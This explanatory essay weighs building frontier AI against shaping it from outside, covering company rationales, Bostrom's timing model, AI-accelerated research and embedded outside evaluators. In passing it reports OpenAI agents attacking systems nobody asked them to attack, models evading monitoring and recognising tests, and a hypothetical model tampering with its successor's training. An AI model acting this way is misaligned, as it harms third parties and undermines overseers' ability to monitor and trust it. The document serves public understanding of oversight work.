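# Building advanced AI or shaping its direction: two strategies for people who want AI to go well

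## What it means to build AI and what it means to shape its direction

The few companies that train the most capable general AI systems of their time are called frontier AI companies. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people inside and around these companies believe advanced AI could do enormous harm, up to human extinction. They want to prevent this harm but disagree about how. Some think the best way is to build the most capable systems themselves, with more care than anyone else would take. Others do research, testing, policy work or campaigning, hoping to change what the companies build or stop them from building it.

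### Two theories of change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which someone expects their work to lead to the outcome they want. The two strategies have different theories of change but aim at the same outcome, advanced AI that does not end in disaster.

In the building strategy, a company trains its own model at or near the frontier and uses the resulting position to make AI safer. The model brings in money and researchers and gets governments to listen to the company. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, lists what a responsible company could do with that position: study safety on models that outsiders don't have, set practices that rivals copy, warn the world credibly if its own tests reveal danger, and lobby for useful rules. All of this requires being at the frontier, or at least works better from there, so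 the company has to keep making its systems more capable.

The other strategy is to influence decisions that other people make. Direction-shaping work aims to change which AI systems get built, how fast, by whom and under what safeguards, without trying to build the most capable one. It includes measuring a model's dangerous abilities and campaigning for development to stop. People who do this work don't need to own a frontier model, but they need others to act on what they say, often companies with commercial reasons not to.

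### Where the organisations came from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in the field, started on the side of building AI. By its own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that getting such a system to share human values would be a serious problem in itself, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. Researchers now call this alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The institute took its current name in 2013 and spent several years on the mathematical foundations of alignment. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their research, or anyone's, would succeed in time. MIRI now holds that "the only reasonable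 response is to stop AI development altogether" until somebody has solved alignment.

The founders of the three companies voiced similar fears and chose to build. Scott Alexander collected their statements on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has said it might be best to pause as superintelligence gets close, so that researchers can analyse the systems in detail. The press introduced OpenAI in 2015 as Elon Musk's company for making sure AI does not destroy the world, and its co-founder Sam Altman said at the time that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. In 2021, a group of OpenAI researchers left to start Anthropic and presented it as a more safety-conscious company.

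These quotations show what the founders said, but their reasons are harder to determine. Alexander guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under cautious leadership so that nobody would have to race. He points out that OpenAI cannot have had the same plan, since its founding probably started a race with DeepMind.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers build it in three stages.

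In **pretraining**, the company feeds the network enormous amounts of text, code and other data, and the network predicts each next fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm compares them with what actually came next and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make such predictions more accurate. This takes months and huge amounts of computing power. A pretraining researcher decides how large to make the network, what data to use and how to get the same result with less computing power.

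A pretrained model can continue a text fluently but is a poor assistant, so staff train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from people's judgements of which answer is better, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Alignment teams do much of their work at this stage because it shapes how the model behaves.

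**Deployment.** The company tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards such as filters and monitoring, and sells access to it. Staff usually get to use a new model before the public does.

Getting one improvement into a model takes many people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design the improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

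The boundary between the first two stages matters to anyone who wants to avoid speeding AI up. In its August 2024 update, 80,000 Hours judged that work after pretraining was less likely to hasten the most powerful systems, because scale, data and better algorithms would drive the next generation. Later evidence has weakened that judgement. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of ability. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Reasoning models arrived along with heavier reinforcement learning in later training, but Epoch AI cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in the same few months. Even so, working on later training is no longer an obvious way to avoid advancing capabilities.

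### What the work is and where people do it

Jobs in AI differ in what the work is and in whether it is done inside a frontier company or outside one. People often confuse the two by treating "works at an AI company" and "builds AI" as the same thing. Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety work is meant to make the systems less dangerous, and policy work is meant to change the rules, whether a government's or a company's own. METR, an outside organisation that comes up often below, is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems and informs the public about them.

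| The work | Inside a frontier AI company | Outside one |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | OpenAI's project to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Nvidia's design of faster chips, which make training cheaper for every company |
| Safety | Anthropic's research on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one | METR's assessments of risk from frontier models |
| Policy | OpenAI's call for a duty on companies to publish their progress in automating AI research | MIRI's campaign to stop AI development |

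80,000 Hours thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies speed AI up, including non-research jobs in marketing and fundraising, because they make the company more successful. It also thinks that someone in a safety role can reduce risk even at a company that is making things more dangerous overall. Jobs outside these companies can also speed AI up, as the chip designer's does.

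### Three hard cases

An alignment researcher at a frontier company makes models more obedient, which makes them more useful, so they sell better and attract more investment. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which 80,000 Hours calls a widely recognised alignment technique that has arguably also sped up the whole field. Companies also have difficulty separating safety work from capability work when they measure their own research. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it had counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability. The true share is therefore higher than 6%, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

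Consider a capabilities engineer who hopes to influence the company. The daily work makes models stronger, and the good it might do depends on a separate event, such as a well-timed objection or a resignation. By the definition above, this is capabilities research, whatever the engineer hopes for. 80,000 Hours advises readers to treat influence over a company's culture as a bonus, not a main reason to take a job.

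METR staff worked at Anthropic as outside evaluators from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their role was close to that of an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to bring in embedded evaluators from several organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that it received no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly for data analysis, and that Anthropic could redact anything non-public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence they found most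 informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

The arrangement did leave room for disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers get an independent conclusion but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

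Companies can also combine the two strategies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI described how its AI was speeding up its research while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### How much AI research AI now does

In December 2026, frontier models work as agents that, given a goal, write and run code and use other software, often for hours without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's models progressed from software tasks that take a person about four minutes, in March 2024, to tasks that take twelve hours two years later. Frontier models still fall short of a good employee on some work. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from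 its own work, and none met its standard for staff, according to its *Our latest work*.

These agents do AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI, though humans still choose the goals. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in the spring, and had some part in more than 90% of it. KSL notes that no part of the work ran fully without people. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They monitor training runs well but fail three-quarters of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

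METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimated pace drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

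A doubling would mean that the researchers themselves had sped up far more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who is at METR but took no part in the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Capability is roughly the product of training compute and the efficiency gains that researchers discover, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to supply the whole increase and must itself grow more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
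2. Discovering those gains takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10 today.

The result depends mostly on the second step. A model that gave labour a larger role than compute would require a smaller speed-up, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimate their own gain at about 12 times, which is consistent with this. But in March, when their estimate was 4 times, the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

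If better models speed up research further, progress compounds, and the simplest extrapolation in Cotra's essay reaches superintelligence within a year. Even if that estimate is too short, compounding progress matters for strategy, because training a new researcher or passing a law takes years, and a company that plans to use its lead to improve safety would have less time to do so.

### Four positions and four disputed questions

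AI safety specialists disagree about where to spend that time. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them and asked what mistakes their field had made. Some said it had fueled a race by supporting the leading companies, while others cited the campaign for a pause. The sample was small, and nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

Four positions have emerged among people who want AI to go well. The first is to build it, in the hope that one careful developer will lead its competitors to adopt better safety practices, an approach called a "race to the top". The second is to stay outside the companies and work on evaluations, policy, or training people for the field. The third is to refuse to build and to press others to stop. The fourth, differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection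 arrives first.

Much of the quarrel between them turns on four questions of fact:

- Does safety research need the most capable models?
- Does safety research itself speed up capabilities?
- Does a safety-minded developer calm the race or intensify it?
- How much can employees change a company from inside?

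## The case for building advanced AI

People who defend building frontier AI rely on two arguments. The first is that advanced AI would cure diseases and raise living standards, so every year without it, people die whom it could have saved. The second is that somebody will build it whatever happens, and the world is safer if careful people lead its development.

### What AI could do for people alive now

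Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest statement of the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much it would speed up science, given that growing cells and running clinical trials would still take time.

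Amodei claims that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things. A handful of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that talent limits the rate of discovery more than laboratory time does. He thinks far more talent could raise the rate at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

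Amodei expects advanced AI to make nearly all natural infectious diseases preventable and treatable, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. Regulators could slow this progress. In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process, and that a surge of AI-designed drugs would create a backlog.

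Amodei is less sure about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve with intelligence than scientific problems are. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head within a decade. He acknowledges that his list of medical advances rests on no rigorous method, and that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also gives a personal reason for urgency, which is that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

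### What a year of delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) quantifies this urgency. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, where the operation may kill the patient but so will the disease. Likewise, superintelligence is risky, but 170,000 people already die every day without it.

In the simplest version, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

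(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The figure is so high because 1,400 is so much larger than 40. If AI added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

People can also wait, and use the time to make the launch safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5% in Bostrom's model), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (about 0.07%), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The delay that gives people the most years of life is then

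*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

If the fraction inside the brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting for the first year then removes about 2 percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5% of people die, but there was a one-in-five chance that launching would have killed them anyway, so the real loss is just under 2%. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has results for many such combinations, including these:

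| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense when safety work moves at a moderate pace. If it moves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it moves very slowly, waiting achieves little unless the risk is very high.

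These results depend heavily on the assumptions. For a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It falls back to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now.

The death rate matters just as much, and Bostrom's is too high for judging short delays. His constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining life of 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With 0.75% in the same formula, the eight-month delay becomes about eleven years. That overcorrects somewhat, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But over the next few years, far fewer people would die during a delay than Bostrom's model implies. The 97% result still holds, because it depends on how long people have left to live, not on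 how many die this year.

Bostrom has another reason for moving fast at first, which would apply even if the death rate were lower. He expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help them. In a more detailed model, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works only if developers can stop at that point. Bostrom also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For instance, work might move to less scrupulous developers or into the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

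All these calculations count only people alive today. Human extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that counting those generations can justify even a very long delay if it makes extinction less likely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching AGI against the danger of other catastrophes while waiting. He found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

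In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said Bostrom should have stated this assumption more prominently. Bostrom apparently replied that governments usually care about even fewer people, since they give little weight to foreigners. In another reply, he apparently wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people. The paper draws no policy conclusion.

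Even if Bostrom's numbers are right, it doesn't follow that any particular company should build AI. Amodei writes that the development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable because market forces drive them, while the risks depend on what people do. If so, one more careful company would not bring the cures much sooner, so the case for it has to be that it would make AI safer.

### Building in order to influence

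Anthropic gives its justification in the document it uses to shape the behaviour of its model. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, acknowledge that the company is in a "peculiar position", since it thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and builds it anyway. They call this a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier than leave it to others. The bet has four premises:

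1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not this company builds it. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, says the recipe is so simple that if one company refuses, others will build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.
2. Some developers are more careful than others, by enough to change the outcome.
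3. A developer has to be at the frontier to make full use of that care.
4. It can earn enough to stay there without giving up the care that was its reason for going.

OpenAI committed itself to the third premise in its 2018 Charter, which sets out to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have any real effect on how AGI changes society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

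The Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The promise follows from the premises, because once one careful developer is about to succeed, a second adds competitive pressure but little extra care. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the promise as one of the ways OpenAI has tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

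OpenAI's chief executive now makes a different case. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the Charter's promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer do so, although the Charter remains on the company's website. Altman's main worry is that a handful of companies could control superintelligence, so he wants to put AI in the hands of as many people as possible. If concentrated power is the main danger, stepping aside for a rival could make it worse.

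In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it works at the frontier because it believes that safety research needs the most capable models, and that somebody has to build an organisation that can put the results into real systems quickly. The company doesn't claim to know how hard alignment will be. If it is easy, Anthropic thinks its choices will matter much less. If it is hard but possible, the company hopes to find safe training methods and spread them. If it is impossible, Anthropic says its job will be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions can prevent dangerous AI from being developed.

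Anthropic admits that this strategy could speed up the technology it fears. It said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

### What a leading developer can do

Anthropic's most ambitious hope is a race to the top, in which AI companies would compete on safety. This would require customers, staff or governments to favour the safer company so strongly that rivals would copy it rather than lose their support. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's founding rationale, Matuschak objects that Anthropic never explained why other companies would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei answers that safety has to be compatible with commercial success, so that rivals can adopt it without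 losing money. Only evidence of what rivals have done can show whether they have adopted it.

A leading developer can also test a new model for dangerous abilities before anyone else has one like it. When it reports a danger, governments have some reason to believe it, because the report may lead to restrictions on its own product. Amodei says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models seriously threaten cybersecurity. He then asked the US government to require outside testing of the most powerful models and to give itself the power to block their release. Such warnings can also advertise a model's capabilities to customers. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

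The same abilities are useful for defence. Altman wants to use new models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and the company that trains a model can start this work before attackers have a similar one.

Askell and colleagues say that commercial success also gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. Amodei credits the company with helping to pass AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. An AI company that lobbies for a rule can offer to apply it to its own frontier model first, which people lobbying from outside can't do.

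Finally, the leading developer can slow down. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, so such a pause could last no longer than that.

Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He describes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep the most advanced hardware from its adversaries, then offer to share the benefits with countries that joined it. The lead would give democracies a few years to build more carefully. The argument depends on the assumption that democracies would use the power better, and Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace by default.

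### Does the argument hold together?

A careful company makes the world safer only if its care removes more risk than its presence adds. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of disaster is 15% if an ordinary developer reaches powerful AI first and 10% if a careful one does. A new company that makes it 20 percentage points more likely that a careful developer will be first lowers the overall risk by one point, a fifth of the five-point difference. But if the extra competition makes everybody hurry and raises the risk by two points, the company has increased the overall risk by one point.

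If all developers are about equally careful, the second premise fails, the five-point difference disappears, and only the added haste is left. Amodei's essays contain evidence on both sides. In January 2026 he was encouraged that "at least some companies" had said they would pay meaningful commercial costs to keep their models from helping bioterrorists, which suggests that others had not. In September he described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He warned against treating this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

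Supporters of the strategy can reply that if companies are equally careful because the others copied the first, the strategy may have worked. That would justify what the first company did, but it would be a weaker reason for another careful company to join.

The first premise, that someone will build powerful AI anyway, isn't enough to justify building it. It shows at most that one company's refusal wouldn't prevent the technology. A company that behaves exactly like the one that would have taken its place does no good by building, so the argument still needs the second premise. Every developer can also use the same excuse, and if each builds because the others will, together they make the prediction come true.

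Amodei replies that an agreement to stop is not possible, because authoritarian governments would not keep to one and nobody could force them to. But by writing "nearly as fast", he concedes that each additional company brings powerful AI a little closer. In January he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but in September he proposed that companies and governments slow it together. He still opposes a halt. So even if powerful AI is inevitable, people can partly choose when it arrives, and in Bostrom's model the timing affects the risk.

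The Charter gives no argument for the third premise beyond its statement that advocacy would not be enough. The strongest support is that only a leading developer can do some things, such as test an unreleased model or give up a lead. Others can also do much of the rest, including lobbying, to some degree.

The fourth premise is that a company can support itself financially without becoming like its rivals. Matuschak complains that Anthropic's rationale never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom he expects to gain from going faster. Askell and colleagues accept that commercial success is central to the company's mission, which makes it harder to sacrifice any of that success. Amodei answers that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year in which it publicly supported AI regulation and chip export controls, even where these went against government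 policy. That is good evidence that a company can speak up and still do well commercially. Holding back a model while competitors release theirs is likely to cost more. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, but it had no product on the market then.

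## The case for shaping AI from outside the companies

When a frontier company declares its own model safe, the people making the judgement usually own shares in the company. Outsiders know less about the model, but they have less to lose by calling it dangerous, so the public has more reason to believe them if they call it safe. People who favour outside work think this independence matters more than the access they give up.

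Outsiders who are freer to speak can inform the public of more dangers than employees can, even if they notice fewer, but only up to a point. A hypothetical employee who noticed 90% of dangers but could publicise only 40% of those would inform the public of 36%. An outsider who noticed half and publicised 90% of those would inform the public of 45%. If the outsider noticed only a third, the figure would drop to 30%, and the employee would be the better source. Outsiders therefore need some access, and they spend much of their effort on getting it without losing their freedom to speak.

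Independence also helps answer people who think talk of AI risk is a marketing trick. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. The survey can't show that they are right, but most of them had no product to promote.

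Some critics think the AI safety field has already lost this advantage. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) says this of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has many supporters in AI safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the plan of letting well-meaning companies race ahead so that they have time to make their systems safe. He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, and that the plan amounts to trusting a few good people with enormous power.

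### Outside evaluation

Outside evaluators test a company's models or safeguards and report what they find. The company may fix a fault because the evaluators pointed it out, or because it knows that governments, customers and journalists will read the report. OpenAI says in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave early versions and launch candidates of its o3 model to the US and UK government institutes and to three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

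Outside evaluators such as METR see only what a company agrees to show them, whereas an auditor can normally demand access to financial records. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. These revealed much more than a test of the finished model would have, but Anthropic still chose what to provide.

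Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators now want to work inside the companies. Some of the worst accidents could happen months before a model's release, while only the company's staff are using it. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which testing the model alone cannot check. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The problem arose early in development, so a check just before release would have come too late.

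Anthropic went furthest in meeting this demand. In October 2026 it announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

Access has allowed METR to reach conclusions that the companies had not reached themselves, such as its doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and reported in October that agents could avoid monitoring in several ways. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, but it now monitors all such runs of its most capable models. Outside evaluation is meant to prompt changes like this, although the timing doesn't prove that METR caused it.

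OpenAI's embedded programme is more restrictive. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, matching a pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later the company published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay can keep a weakness from attackers until the company has repaired it, but it can also postpone bad news until after a launch. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

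Some details of all four agreements are public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for METR and Goodfire. The table compares all four with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish | What the company can withhold |
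|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Its own conclusions, with no company veto | Non-public information, including evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, including the limits of its work | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
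| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redaction | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work proceeds, after redaction | Confidential information |

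Goodfire's role is the least independent, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, and will be able to read the raw text in which models reason before they answer. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for the computing but not for the staff's labour, and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The serious weakness is that Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. If Apollo is right that much of the danger arises before release, the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the models that matter most. A safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, will receive the full report, so any response to the unpublished results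 depends on that committee.

Apollo has six people and four months, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches the team, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees are the ones who tell evaluators what they have missed. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company is quietly abandoning. OpenAI replies that no standard yet exists for this kind of work, that assessors can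 ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access, since each one is another target for spies and thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But security is a weak reason for a company to sit in on an interview about its own safety procedures.

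The terms are still better than silence. An evaluator who can write "OpenAI removed the evidence for this claim" gives readers a reason to discount the claim or to press the company. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists and has credible participants, but insists that it breaks Altman's promise. OpenAI set it up voluntarily, and nobody can force the company to continue it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can keep working without a company's goodwill, but it cannot use that money to regain access the company has withdrawn.

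### Government institutes

Governments can require AI companies to provide access to their models. Several have set up institutes to test advanced models, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European AI Office. Their staff can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and they advise the officials who could turn a finding into a rule. Technical researchers at these institutes can work on models before release without taking a company's salary. The institutes also need outside help; METR, for example, works with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

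An institute has influence only if politicians give it money and powers. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft American law, the Great American AI Act, that would have strengthened and funded the "embattled" CAISI and applied a version of the strictest state AI laws nationwide. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent AI safety groups rejected the bargain, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against one of the bill's sponsors. Leicht, a policy writer who liked the draft, thinks the groups were betting that a better offer would come later. If none does, CAISI will have missed the support in this bill without getting anything better.

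### Technical policy research

Officials need people to draft rules they could adopt. Technical policy researchers look for something a regulator can measure that tracks the danger closely enough to be worth regulating. An early candidate was the amount of computing used in training. A law might apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards.

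A fixed threshold can stop tracking danger, because developers now get much of a model's ability from later training and from letting it reason for longer when it answers. Two models on the same side of the threshold can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht cites this threshold and a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as examples of demands that have become unworkable. He sees this as a reason to be modest about what to ask for. It is also a reason to keep employing people who can revise the rules, since a legislature that has passed a threshold will need someone to tell it when to change the number. Their work will have no effect, though, unless someone in power wants a rule.

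### Public advocacy

Advocates try to create that demand. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the campaign group ControlAI gets people's attention, through advertisements for the public and cold emails to politicians, and then explains the risks to them. In just over a year, the group briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 lawmakers have backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. Some people had warned Alfour that the attempt could backfire and that it would be wiser to stick to current issues.

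The response suggests that politicians are more willing to talk about extinction than many specialists assumed. It is weaker evidence of influence over companies, because lawmakers risk little by supporting a campaign, but voting for binding rules means a fight with the industry.

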